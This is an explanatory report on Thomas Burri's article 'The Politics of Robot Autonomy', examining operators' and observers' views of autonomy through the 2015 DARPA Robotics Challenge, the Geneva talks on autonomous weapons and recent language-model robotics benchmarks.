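# Thomas Burri's "The Politics of Robot Autonomy" and the framing of autonomous systems

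## The article and its two meanings of robot autonomy

In *The Politics of Robot Autonomy* (2016), the international lawyer Thomas Burri described a technical and a philosophical understanding of autonomy, and declined to call either the true one. Engineers call a robot autonomous when it can carry out a task without human help, while philosophers use the word for self-government, the capacity to choose one's own ends and to answer for them. People arguing about "robot autonomy" in cars, care robots and weapons therefore often mean different things by it, even in the same conversation.

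People who worked on military robots knew this confusion well. Paul Scharre, a former US Army infantryman then at a Washington think tank, wrote for Just Security in 2014 that he could not tell exactly what the participants in a debate on autonomous weapons were talking about. The phrase "autonomous robot" could bring to mind a Roomba, the household vacuum cleaner, or the Terminator. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, Scharre (2015) argued that nobody should call a machine autonomous without naming the task it does alone. Burri instead asked why the confusion persists.

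Burri teaches international and European law at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland and, according to his RegHorizon profile, has worked on robots, law and ethics since 2012. (He is not Susanne Burri, the philosopher who wrote the chapter *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2017).) His article is the last in a special issue of the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, volume 7, issue 2, dated June 2016. Cambridge University Press put the article online in January 2017. The issue's five articles came out of a St. Gallen conference on 26 and 27 June 2015, as Burri and Wildhaber (2016) explain in their *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Man and the Machine*. Three weeks before the conference, Burri was in California at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots held by the US military's research agency. His two cases are that contest and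 the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had helped start. Cambridge's public page has the abstract and most of the 130 notes but not the body of the article, so this report attributes to Burri only what the abstract, those notes and the editors' introduction show.

### Operators and observers

Burri calls the technical understanding of autonomy the operators' view. Someone who takes this view asks what a particular machine can do now, by means of code and programming. The view comes naturally to people who build or run robots, because they have seen their machines fail.

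The philosophical understanding of autonomy is the view of observers, who judge robots from outside and ask what robots may become. Campaigners against weapons that nobody has built yet are the obvious example.

The two views can coexist for a long time, since "this robot cannot manage stairs" does not contradict "robots will one day fight wars". Trouble starts when both sides use the word "autonomous" to make their claims. An engineer can truthfully report that autonomous robots have been on sale for years, and a campaigner can truthfully reply that fully autonomous robots do not exist. Each will suspect the other of ignorance or bad faith.

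In a note, Burri warns against reading "operators" and "observers" as two groups of people, saying that his subject is the views more than the people who hold them. The note discusses Bryant Walker Smith, an American law scholar who had sorted ideas of robot control by profession. In Smith's sketch, the engineer pictures a control loop with sensors and actuators, the lawyer a principal giving authority to an agent, and the public runaway cars and killer robots.

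People can therefore hold the view that others wouldn't expect of them, and Burri gives two examples. The first is perhaps John MacBride, a former lieutenant colonel whom Burri describes as a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. As a career soldier, he might be expected to think like an operator rather than an observer. The second is the *New York Times* reporter John Markoff, who moved the opposite way in "Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away", an article he wrote before the California contest. Burri thinks this direction is rarer. The definitions also allow engineers to take the observers' view, and Burri observes that robotics companies project it in their advertising.

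Allowing that anyone may hold either view makes the distinction more believable, since members of a profession rarely all agree, but it also makes the distinction harder to test. A survey of roboticists and campaigners could show how strongly each group tends toward one view, but it could not refute the distinction. The evidence has to come from examining, case by case, what people say about machines.

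### Operational and moral autonomy

The two views rest on two kinds of autonomy, which Christen, Burri and colleagues (2017) distinguish in *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems*. The Swiss defence ministry's technology centre paid for this white paper, and Burri worked mainly on its law chapter. According to the paper, the word "autonomy" goes back to Greek city-states that wanted independence from the Persian Empire. Enlightenment philosophers then developed the idea of moral autonomy, the self-governance on which moral responsibility rests.

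Roboticists usually mean operational autonomy, which is much less demanding. A robot has it if it can complete a given task without human intervention, though a person may still supervise. By this definition, a toaster is autonomous because it ejects the bread once it is warm enough. So is a heating system that senses the temperature of a house and switches the heaters on and off.

Many people will object to calling a toaster autonomous, and Christen and colleagues admit that the point is controversial. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, reserve the word for more complex abilities. The white paper treats operational autonomy as a matter of degree along several dimensions. These include how far removed the operator is, how vague the orders can be, and how long and how far the machine can run before a person has to step in. A factory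 floor where nothing changes demands less of a machine than a city street, and a robot that recharges itself depends less on people than one that somebody has to plug in. The study excludes machines that score low on these dimensions, such as land mines, however much harm they do.

The white paper expects present and near-future robots to have only operational autonomy, not moral autonomy, but allows that later systems might score high enough to count as moral agents.

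The distinction between operators and observers only roughly matches the one between operational and moral autonomy, because observers can also worry about operational autonomy. A weapon that picked out its own targets twenty years from now would need no ends of its own and no conscience, but its operational autonomy would be alarming. Someone who worries about such a weapon is still taking the observers' view, because the worry concerns what robots may become. Telling that person that no machine has free will does not address the worry. It is also a mistake to think that a machine becomes responsible for anything because it runs for a week without help.

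### One vacuum cleaner, seen twice

At the exhibition beside the California contest, Burri talked to staff of iRobot, which makes the Roomba. In a note on the "perils of using Roomba", he cites a *Guardian* report from February 2015 about a robot vacuum cleaner that caught a South Korean woman's hair while she slept. The headline put "eaten" in inverted commas. Burri's notes do not analyse the accident, but it illustrates the difference between the two views well.

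In the operators' view, the machine has operational autonomy for this one task, because once the owner presses a button or sets a timer, it finds its way around the furniture and covers the floor with nobody steering. It scores modestly on the other dimensions because the job is simple, the flat is small, and the order is very precise. What happened to the woman was a failure of sensing, since the machine could not distinguish hair on a rug from hair on a head. An engineer would consider a cut-out for a jammed brush, or a warning in the manual about people who sleep on the floor.

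An observer starts from the same facts but notices that a machine was moving through a home, close to a sleeping person, and that nobody was in a position to stop it. Later models may carry cameras or an arm. The observer asks what people should let such machines do while no one is watching, and who is responsible when the object in the way is a human being. The word "eaten" fits this view because it implies that the machine has an appetite, though the observer doesn't have to believe that it does. An observer can accept that the vacuum cleaner didn't choose its purpose and that nobody would blame it, and still worry that the episode is a sign of what may come.

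Official definitions can settle whether a machine counts as autonomous without addressing this worry. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) quote a working definition from a 2016 study of European civil law rules for robotics, in which one characteristic of a smart autonomous robot is that it "acquires autonomy through sensors and/or by exchanging data with its environment". A vacuum cleaner with a working bump sensor could meet that criterion.

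The engineer and the observer may agree on every fact about what happened in that flat, but they disagree about which facts deserve attention. This is where Burri's refusal to rank the two views is most persuasive. The refusal has a limit, though, because the observers' view includes forecasts, which can be wrong. If a campaigner says that a certain weapon is years away and it takes half a century, the campaigner made a mistake, whatever the merits of thinking about the future. Burri is careful to write in the abstract that neither understanding is "necessarily" truer than the other. That claim is about two ways of using a word, not the accuracy of any particular prediction.

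### An old distinction and a new question

Pim Haselager, a philosopher of cognitive science, had described the two meanings eleven years before Burri, in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2005). He wrote that roboticists had come to use "autonomy" for the independent performance of tasks, while philosophers meant the capacity to choose goals for oneself, and that the gap was too wide for a straightforward debate between them. To narrow it, he proposed that both sides work on what makes a goal genuinely one's own. He suggested that goals belong to a system because it must constantly work to keep its body stable. A robot vacuum cleaner's return to its charging dock is at least the right sort of behaviour to ask about, though the battery seems to matter to the owner and not to the machine.

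The same distinction appears in a 2010 report by Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, which Burri quotes in his notes. Alston noted that "autonomous" could describe a machine able to act on moral and ethical reasoning, or merely one that acts independently of human control. His examples of the second were a drone that takes off and lands by itself and a thermometer. Burri also credits the legal scholar Melinda Lohmann with a distinction much like his own, between a technical and a social-science understanding of autonomy.

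The closest forerunner may be *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* (2014), published in *Ethics and Information Technology*. It argues that "autonomy" works as a metaphor when people apply it to military robots, and that they then treat the robots' autonomy as a black box. The questions about responsibility change significantly once one looks at how designers understand and build autonomy. This is close to advising the observers to talk to the operators.

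Burri adds an explanation of why both meanings persist in policy debate. He argues that certain real-life factors drive each understanding and that each has its own justification, so a better definition alone will not displace either. Later research supports at least the claim that both persist. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, a 2024 review, found that many papers in that field use "autonomy" as a plain label, as in "autonomous vehicle", while others tie it to mind, agency or free will. To address this, it proposes a taxonomy of six forms of autonomy, according to the Sentience Institute's summary. But the same finding can also count against Burri, because researchers in human-robot interaction have no treaty to negotiate and still use the word inconsistently. Part of what he attributes to real-life factors may just be the ordinary ambiguity of a word with two meanings.

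### Deconstruction, and the case for not bothering

Burri calls his method deconstruction, and his main frame of reference is "Deconstructive Practice and Legal Theory", a 1987 article by the American legal scholar Jack Balkin. The term comes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida and means a way of reading that shows what an apparently settled opposition or concept depends on and leaves out. Balkin turned this into a technique lawyers could use. The lawyer finds a pair of ideas in which one is treated as basic and the other as derived or exceptional, then reverses the ranking for the sake of argument to see what this reveals. The reversal usually shows that the first idea depends on the second, but it is not meant to make the second idea the basic one.

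Applied to robot autonomy, the exercise might start with an engineer who regards the technical meaning as basic and the talk of self-governing machines as science fiction. Yet "without human intervention" makes sense only by comparison with a human who could have intervened, and someone has to decide whether setting the timer or writing the software counts as intervention. The technical definition therefore depends on an idea of self-direction that it was supposed to do without.

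A philosopher who regards self-government as the true meaning of autonomy, and thinks engineers have debased the word, still needs engineers to say anything about future robots, because any such account has to start with today's robots. So neither the engineer's meaning nor the philosopher's ranks above the other, which fits Burri's thesis.

One can reasonably consider this debate over definitions a waste of time. The Italian legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo complained in *The Law of Robots* (2013) of "recurring stalemates on definitional issues" and decided it was more pragmatic to concentrate on the law. Burri quotes the complaint but thinks the stalemates confirm that the concept of autonomy needs critical deconstruction.

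Pagallo's approach is hard to improve on for the vacuum cleaner. A court can decide whether the manufacturer owes the woman compensation by asking whether the product was defective, without settling what autonomy is. The diplomats in Geneva cannot avoid that question in the same way, because they are discussing "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and which weapons that covers depends on what they take "autonomous" to mean.

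## The evidence: a robot contest and a campaign against killer robots

Burri watched robots and talked to the people who had built them in California, but for the Geneva weapons talks he relied on what campaigners, UN officials and diplomats had written. In the notes to *The Politics of Robot Autonomy*, he lists the times of his conversations in California. On 5 June 2015, the first day of the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, he had four conversations at a booth called Meet the Robots, at about 5.00, 5.15, 5.30 and 5.45 pm. The next day he talked to ten exhibitors at the exhibition between 9.30 am and 2.45 pm.

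Burri also filmed the contest. One video shows Running Man, a humanoid robot from Florida, taking its last steps over a heap of rubble, and Burri adds that the few steps before those took several minutes. In another, he asks viewers to notice how nimbly the spectators in the foreground are walking around.

### Eight tasks and a bad radio link

DARPA set the teams eight tasks of the kind a rescuer might face in a damaged nuclear plant. The robot had to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power drill, carry out a surprise task, cross rubble or debris, and climb stairs. Each team had one run of up to an hour on each of the two days. Of the 23 teams, three completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report.

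DARPA made the radio link bad on purpose. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, explained in Defense One's *Here's What The Military's Top Roboticist Is Afraid Of* that shielding in the reactor buildings at Fukushima had stopped wireless signals from getting out. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA's Robotics Challenge* (2015) reports that DARPA imitated this by giving operators, once their robot was indoors, a permanent connection of 9,600 bits per second and a faster one only in short bursts. At 9,600 bits per second, a one-megabyte photograph takes about fourteen minutes to arrive.

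A team that controlled every joint manually would have spent much of its hour waiting for pictures. DARPA wanted robots to do more of the work under human supervision, and it announced the $2 million prize as one for "human-supervised robot technology".

### How MIT's robot walked

Burri's notes present MIT's robot as an example of supervised autonomy, in which a person gives high-level commands and the robot works out and performs the movements. The robot, Helios, was one of several copies of Atlas, a humanoid that Boston Dynamics had built. Burri quotes the team's own technical description of how it walked, which comes down to four steps:

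1. A laser scanner sweeps the ground in front of the robot, and software marks the obstacles.
2. The software computes regions where a foot can safely go. It makes each region convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. This keeps the next calculation manageable.
3. A second program looks for a sequence of footsteps through these regions. It has to choose a region for each step, which is an either-or decision, and then an exact position within the region, which can vary continuously.
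4. The software works out how the pressure under the robot's feet should shift from step to step, and a controller moves the joints accordingly.

None of this requires the robot to know why it is crossing the rubble. The operators supplied the purpose and also guided how the robot carried out each task, as Marion, Fallon and colleagues explain in *Director*, a paper on the MIT team's control software. The team broke each task into small steps in advance. Getting through a door meant finding it, walking to it, opening it and walking through. Opening it meant locating the handle, reaching for it, grasping it, turning it and pushing. At each step the operator could approve the planned motion, correct the software's estimate of where the handle was, or take over completely and then return control to the software.

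The division of labour between operator and robot was sometimes surprising. The software could plan arm movements that avoided collisions, but the calculation took 10 to 60 seconds and the resulting motions were often awkward, so the team switched this function off and had the operator watch for collisions. The team did trust the robot to walk eight to ten steps at a time on uneven ground. When the connection failed during one walk at the finals, Helios finished its planned steps and then stood balancing.

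Helios had operational autonomy during that walk but not over the whole course, which supports Scharre's advice to name the task before calling a machine autonomous.

### Did autonomy help?

Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, which could roll on tracks built into its limbs, worked in much the same way. Its operators gave general instructions, and CHIMP planned and carried out the movements using a 3D model of its surroundings. The team leader, Tony Stentz, said in an interview screened at the finals that his team had been adding autonomy to make the robot faster and less dependent on the radio link.

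By contrast, a member of the University of Bonn team told Burri that its robot, Momaro, had "very little autonomy" because the competition hardly rewarded it. According to Knight (2015), in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, nine people controlled the robot across the different tasks, and at one point one of them wore a virtual-reality headset and steered with gestures. The team had flown in with the robot in their personal luggage and taped it together minutes before the start. Momaro completed seven of the eight tasks in 34 minutes.

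Burri writes that this put Bonn in first place on the first day, which seems to be a mistake. Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session* reported that only CHIMP had all eight points after day one. But Bonn did finish fourth overall, ahead of the much more autonomous Helios, which came seventh with the same number of points and a slower time.

The comparison does not show that autonomy was unhelpful, because Momaro and Helios also had very different bodies. Bonn's result may owe as much to Momaro's wheels as to the nine people. Momaro had four legs with wheels on them, and Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that such hybrids did very well on flat floors. Momaro never attempted the stairs. Helios had to balance on two legs and fell over.

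The three teams that beat Bonn all described combining human control with robot autonomy. KAIST, the South Korean university that won, credited a balance between human operation and the robot's own recognition of its surroundings. The Florida team, in second place, used a sliding scale on which a person made more of the decisions when the robot seemed stuck or a simulation predicted trouble. Carnegie Mellon, in third, described a similar approach.

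*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence than winners' explanations of why they won, which deserve some suspicion. The researchers sent observers into the control rooms of the 20 teams that agreed to take part, and watched all 23 robots on the field. They split each task into subtasks, recorded attempts, times and critical incidents, and compared these with how each team controlled its robot. Teams tended to do better if they balanced the abilities of operator and robot, or if they merged data from several sensors and let operators view the result from different reference points. There were few teams, and they differed in hardware and much else, so these correlations cannot show how much any one choice mattered. But they make the Bonn team member's remark look too simple, because the contest seems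 to have rewarded a sensible division of labour, which is compatible with a good deal of autonomy.

Atkeson and colleagues, who also competed, asked the other teams how much autonomy they had used and concluded that no robot was fully remote-controlled or fully autonomous. Typically a person pointed out an object, the software refined its position and size, and the robot carried out a plan that programmers had written for that task. Operator error was also a major problem, and each of the top six teams had a serious one that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. So Burri was right that the robots at the finals depended heavily on people, but using people to make up for missing autonomy carried its own risks.

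Pratt described the robots in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In June he told Knight that they were "mostly just puppets". In August he told Defense One that the KAIST robot had task-level autonomy, meaning that once told to cut the hole in the wall, it could do so without talking back and forth to its operators. Both descriptions are defensible. The robot could do the job alone because its programmers knew in advance what the job would involve, but it could not have coped with wide variations. Atkeson and colleagues add that no robot could have acted on an instruction such as "turn valve 204", given as one might give it to a person.

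Pratt's two interviews fit Burri's scheme poorly. He was talking about present machines in both, and so taking the operators' view, yet he made the robots sound barely autonomous in June and impressively autonomous in August. The distinction between present and future cannot explain this difference, which arose because he was comparing the robots with a person in June and with a remote-controlled machine in August.

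### What the customers wanted

At the exhibition, Burri asked about machines already on sale. RE2, which made robotic arms, gave him the impression that customers wanted little autonomy. He heard similar views from iRobot and the drone maker Flyability and, less strongly, from another exhibitor, Ctrl.me. iRobot's staff gave the clearest example, indicating that the armed forces want no autonomy near an improvised explosive device that somebody has to disarm.

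This evidence is useful because it distinguishes what engineers can build from what buyers will accept. It also shows that acceptance depends heavily on the robot's job. A Roomba that misjudges a table leg does little damage, but a soldier near a bomb has good reason to want a human controlling the robot.

But the exhibitors were speaking for their customers, and Burri did not interview the customers. Companies that sell remote-controlled machines also have a reason to say that people want remote control. And a customer who refuses autonomy today does not necessarily object to it in principle. The same bomb-disposal officer might accept it from a machine with ten years of good results.

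A more general reason for care is that what roboticists say about autonomy may depend partly on who is asking. After a 2014 workshop in Utrecht, Rommetveit, Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues reported in *Making robotic autonomy through science, ethics and law?* that roboticists "relate strategically to robot autonomy in their daily work". If this is right, roboticists might tell a law professor visiting their trade stand something different from what they would tell a funding agency.

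### The case against weapons that did not exist

Pratt also commented on Burri's second case. When Defense One asked him about a call by Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others to ban autonomous weapons, he replied that it was the wrong time to decide, because people first needed to learn what was possible. He said the call rested on "an emotional fear of a far future thing", and he thought such systems might even prevent lethal mistakes.

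The campaigners wanted fully autonomous weapons banned before anyone built them. Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard argued for this in *Losing Humanity*, a report published in November 2012. The report sorts robotic weapons by the human's role. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human *on* the loop, it selects targets and attacks by itself, but a person supervises and can override it. With a human *out of* the loop, it selects targets and attacks without any human input.

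Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon in the middle category as fully autonomous if a person supervised it so loosely that the supervision made no real difference. Someone therefore has to decide how much supervision is enough. A robot can also change category during a single job. Helios was in the first category while its operator was approving a plan, and close to the third while it walked on without a working radio link.

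Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the matter at the Human Rights Council in April 2013. He described his report as "a call for a pause". He wanted every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of lethal autonomous robots until states had agreed on an international framework. Although not a permanent ban, the moratorium would have stopped almost everything except research.

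States chose a slower process. At the end of 2013 the parties to the CCW, the UN convention that restricts particular conventional weapons, agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in Geneva the following year. The experts met again in 2015 and in 2016, when they proposed turning their meetings into a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Burri's article appeared at roughly that stage.

Burri tracks how Human Rights Watch described the weapons over this period. In May 2014 it wrote that fully autonomous weapons "have yet to be created", and in April 2015 that they "do not yet exist". That November it added that they were "years, not decades, away". Each time it also said that technology was moving toward them. These statements are a clear example of the observers' view. Burri also cites lawyers who opposed a ban, among them Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who called it "insupportable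 as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense".

The delegates had trouble connecting that future to weapons already in service. Conn (2016) reports in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* that they usually mentioned only two or three deployed systems that might qualify, such as Israel's Harpy and an American system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells. Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, tried to improve on this by compiling a database of 284 weapon systems and coding each for about 20 capabilities. Most "smart" weapons scored high on moving by themselves and identifying targets, but few, if any, could set goals or make plans.

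### Is "meaningful human control" any clearer?

One way to avoid the trouble with "autonomous" is to ask about the people instead of the machine. Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for what people must keep whenever they use force. The American law scholar Rebecca Crootof called the idea "immensely popular". Burri, who had read the chairperson's draft report on the 2015 meeting, was less sure of its popularity.

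Burri's main objection to "meaningful human control" is that the notion resembles that of autonomy. The technical definition of autonomy already left somebody to decide what counts as human intervention, and a demand for meaningful human control leaves somebody to decide how much intervention is enough. Burri notes that another scholar, Thompson Chengeta, proposed separate standards of control for states, manufacturers, programmers and soldiers. Burri agrees that people must explore such questions, but takes them as further proof that the two notions are alike.

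Crootof had similarly complained that there was "no consensus" on what meaningful human control required. Burri makes the same objection to her own definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on the weapon "independently" selecting and engaging targets. It is just as unclear how independent the weapon has to be.

Crootof supplies part of a good reply to Burri. She treats the lack of consensus as a necessary drawback of broad support. States that would never have agreed on a definition of autonomy could agree that human control mattered, which gave them something to negotiate about. Diplomats often agree on a phrase before debating what it means.

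The other half of the reply is that people can break the phrase down. Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 did so in a paper for the 2016 meeting. They asked, among other things, whether the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, whether its users have accurate information, and whether a human can act and intervene in time. A delegate can apply each of these questions to an actual weapon, which no one can do with the word "meaningful" alone. The list doesn't settle how predictable the technology must be or how timely the intervention, so a narrower version of Burri's objection still stands.

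He also seems to overstate the resemblance. For decades, warships have carried a gun called the Phalanx to shoot down incoming missiles. Pratt explained that it fires at objects so small and fast that no person could be inside them. Once switched on, it picks its targets and fires faster than any human could, so by most definitions it is highly autonomous. Yet a captain who turns it on at sea, knowing what it will shoot at, arguably keeps meaningful control over it. If the same gun stood in a city and fired at anything that moved, it would be no more autonomous, but people would have much less control over it. Autonomy describes what the weapon does alone, while control also depends on where, when and against what people use it.

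Roff had her own doubts about the older language of loops. She told Conn that people will always decide to use these weapons, and that nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find that an aeroplane has gone to war on its own. In that sense a human is always somewhere in the loop, so a delegate learns very little about what might go wrong from hearing that there is one.

### Two events that suited the argument

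Burri's two cases are vivid and cover much of what people were saying about robots in 2015, but they may make the contrast between the two views look sharper than it is. He met the engineers at an event where their robots kept falling over in public, which gave them reason to be modest. For the campaigners, he relied on documents they had written to persuade governments to act before it was too late. He might have found bold engineers at robotics start-ups seeking investors, and cautious diplomats in informal conversations in Geneva.

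Another weakness of the California evidence is that DARPA's rules and the teams' budgets partly determined how much autonomy the robots showed. Dennis Hong, who led one of the teams, told Computerworld that many teams used little autonomy because they lacked time and money, and because robots under human control were faster. But another team, run by Worcester Polytechnic Institute with Carnegie Mellon, did the opposite under the same rules. A month before the finals, its robot still needed two hours for a course with a one-hour limit. The engineers made the operators more efficient and gave the robot much more autonomy than it had in 2013, and it finished its first run at the finals with about 30 seconds to spare.

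A longer blackout, or a course the teams had not seen in advance, would have changed the trade-off again. Atkeson and colleagues judged that the permanent 9,600-bit link let teams rely too much on the human operator. The finals are therefore good evidence of what supervised robots could do in June 2015 under one set of rules, but much weaker evidence of how much autonomy engineers could have built, or wanted to build, under different rules.

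## Why the two views diverge and what is political about it

The notes to the fourth part of *The Politics of Robot Autonomy* point to five reasons why the word "autonomy" kept its two meanings after the June 2015 contest: different time horizons, commercial interest, campaign strategy, anthropomorphism, and the confusion of robotics with artificial intelligence. DARPA's rules help explain how much autonomy the robots showed at the contest, but not why the two meanings persisted.

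### Time horizon

In August 2015, Pratt told Defense One that putting machines like the contest robots to work was "still many, many years off" because they first had to become cheaper, more effective and more reliable. Three months later, Human Rights Watch forecast that autonomous weapons were "years, not decades, away", based on precursors and military planning documents. The two statements concern different machines and hardly conflict. Yet Pratt thought there was time to learn more before deciding on a ban, while Human Rights Watch thought time was running out.

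Explaining the divergence by time horizon is close to circular, because Burri already defines the two views by whether they concern the present or the future. People's work partly explains why they choose one horizon over the other. A contest team has an hour to get its robot round the course, so it focuses on what the robot can do now. A treaty takes years to negotiate, so diplomats who considered only existing weapons would always act too late.

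People who look ahead also disagree about what they see, and some do not expect a robot uprising. Burri cites the economics commentator Martin Wolf, who considered current progress minor compared with earlier industrial revolutions, and the philosopher Patrick Lin, who complained that scenarios of robots subjugating humanity "continually overshadow more urgent and plausible issues".

### Commercial interest

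Burri cites a film by the German company Kuka as a case of a robotics company projecting the observers' view in its advertising. The film, published in March 2014, showed one of Kuka's robots narrowly losing at table tennis to Timo Boll, a famous German player. It emerged only later that the film was fake and no game had taken place. Burri adds that Boston Dynamics' February 2016 film of its new Atlas robot also needs careful interpretation.

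Companies have a reason to advertise this way, since investors pay for what a machine may become. Money was plentiful. Pratt left DARPA after the contest to run a new research centre for Toyota, which was investing $1 billion in artificial intelligence in the United States.

But the Kuka film is an odd example of the observers' view. It purported to show what a robot could already do, which is the operators' question, and the claim was false. A journalist can expose that kind of falsehood by finding out whether anyone played the match, but nobody can check a company's hopes for 2030 in the same way.

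Commercial interest also doesn't favour one view in general, though it may explain why a company adjusts its meaning of "autonomy" to its audience. The exhibitors in California told Burri that their customers wanted little autonomy, which gives a salesman good reason to describe the product as an operator would. Burri passes on a rumour that the Atlas film made Google, which then owned Boston Dynamics, lose interest in robotics.

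### Land mines and blinding lasers

Campaigners had a tactical reason to talk about the future, because they wanted states to repeat an earlier success. *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 report by Human Rights Watch, took the ban on blinding lasers as its model. In 1995, states had agreed under the CCW to prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies had brought them into general use. Burri's notes also discuss the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which showed what a determined campaign could achieve but came after mines had been killing civilians for decades.

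The case for banning a weapon before it exists is that armies rarely give up weapons they have come to rely on. Ian Kerr and Katie Szilagyi, whom Burri cites, make a legal version of this argument. They argue that because the law of war is neutral towards new technology, autonomous weapons will change what commanders regard as militarily necessary once they are available. If Kerr and Szilagyi are right, waiting to see how the weapons turn out will make them harder to ban.

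Other lawyers cited in Burri's notes were unconvinced. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman wanted states to develop existing codes of conduct step by step. Rosa Brooks argued, with some humour, that killer robots could hardly have a worse record than human beings. The precedents are also imperfect. A blinding laser is a single-purpose device, whereas autonomy is a feature that many weapons can have to some degree. Miguel de Larrinaga and Claire Turenne Sjolander, who studied the mine ban, concluded that it held "no single transformative lesson" for other policy issues, a finding that Burri drily says should interest Human Rights Watch.

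The same two scholars described mines as machines that "lie in wait for their human victims" and cannot tell a soldier's footstep from that of an old woman gathering firewood. This description makes mines seem beyond the control of any soldier or state. Burri thinks the observers would probably apply the passage unchanged to autonomous robots.

The comparison with land mines is revealing because a mine has almost no operational autonomy. Like the robot that campaigners fear, it kills without anyone deciding at that moment whether this person should die. Campaigners seem to care much more about that missing decision than about how sophisticated the machine is.

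### Anthropomorphism

Most of the robots in the California contest looked at least somewhat human. Burri watched the spectators' faces when a robot fell over or had some kind of fit, and concluded that they were treating it as a person. Researchers also treat robots as people. A group in Cambridge and Zurich built a machine that made and improved other machines, and news coverage called them a "mother robot" and its "children". Burri also quotes the law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart, who observed that few people have seen an actual robot and so must rely on depictions.

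A machine with legs and a head could encourage the observers' view, because it makes people wonder what it wants, which is a question about autonomy in the philosophical sense.

Burri's examples make it doubtful, though, that seeing human traits in robots leads people to one view rather than the other. The spectators in California sympathised with robots that were failing in front of them, which should have taught them the operators' lesson. *Time*'s reporter Lev Grossman called robots "pretty much idiots", using a human insult to express a low opinion of what they could do. The warning that anthropomorphic terms "create false expectations" came from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist prominent in the campaign against autonomous weapons. Seeing human traits in machines seems to make either view more vivid.

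### Go, cars and kitchens

The last cause is that people confuse robots with artificial intelligence. Burri follows George Bekey, who wrote a textbook on autonomous robots and distinguished robots from software as being "embodied and situated in the real world". A program can win at the board game Go without physically moving the stones, but people who read about its victories may still conclude that capable robots are close.

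Burri replied first that progress in artificial intelligence "tends to be sectoral". He wrote in 2016 that success at Go did not carry over easily to other games, let alone to completely different tasks, and that a self-driving car was far from being able to cook a meal. His second reply was that programmers encounter surprises in the physical world. When researchers built a swarm of a thousand small robots, it behaved in ways that their idealised mathematical models had not predicted.

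Ten years later, one general-purpose model has tried both tasks in the comparison between driving and cooking. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes demonstrations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sliced cucumbers and drove a car in a parking lot. Earlier language models could break a job into steps but needed other software to produce the movements, whereas Astra can specify the positions that a robot's gripper has to reach. Driving in a parking lot is easier than driving on a street, and slicing cucumbers is only a small part of cooking, but nobody had to build a separate system for each task.

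Demonstrations are weak evidence, because people tend to publish the ones that worked. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a better test. The firm gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera, and set them ten tasks. For each task, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. The firm then tested it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

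GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest version, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Success in a simulation does not guarantee success with a real robot, a difficulty Burri also raises in his notes. Results on real machines are lower but rising fast. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It averaged 41.2% success, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.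 Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on another real-robot benchmark, and that each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115.

Playground, which evaluates robot software, also has evidence on whether progress is still sectoral. Among 21 language models, those that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots (rank correlation 0.81), so skill seems to carry over between quite different tasks. But the newest leading models control robots much better than their coding scores predict. Playground believes that the laboratories tuned them specifically for robots, though its public data cannot confirm this. If Playground is right, some recent progress is sectoral.

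Google DeepMind has developed a more specialised model, trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced it on 10 November as the company's most capable model of this kind. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial in which Apollo 2 humanoids sorted metal brackets into containers at Mercedes plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. One model tracked the job's progress while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Burri's notes cite a German news story from February 2016 about the Sindelfingen plant "dismissing" robots in favour of human workers.

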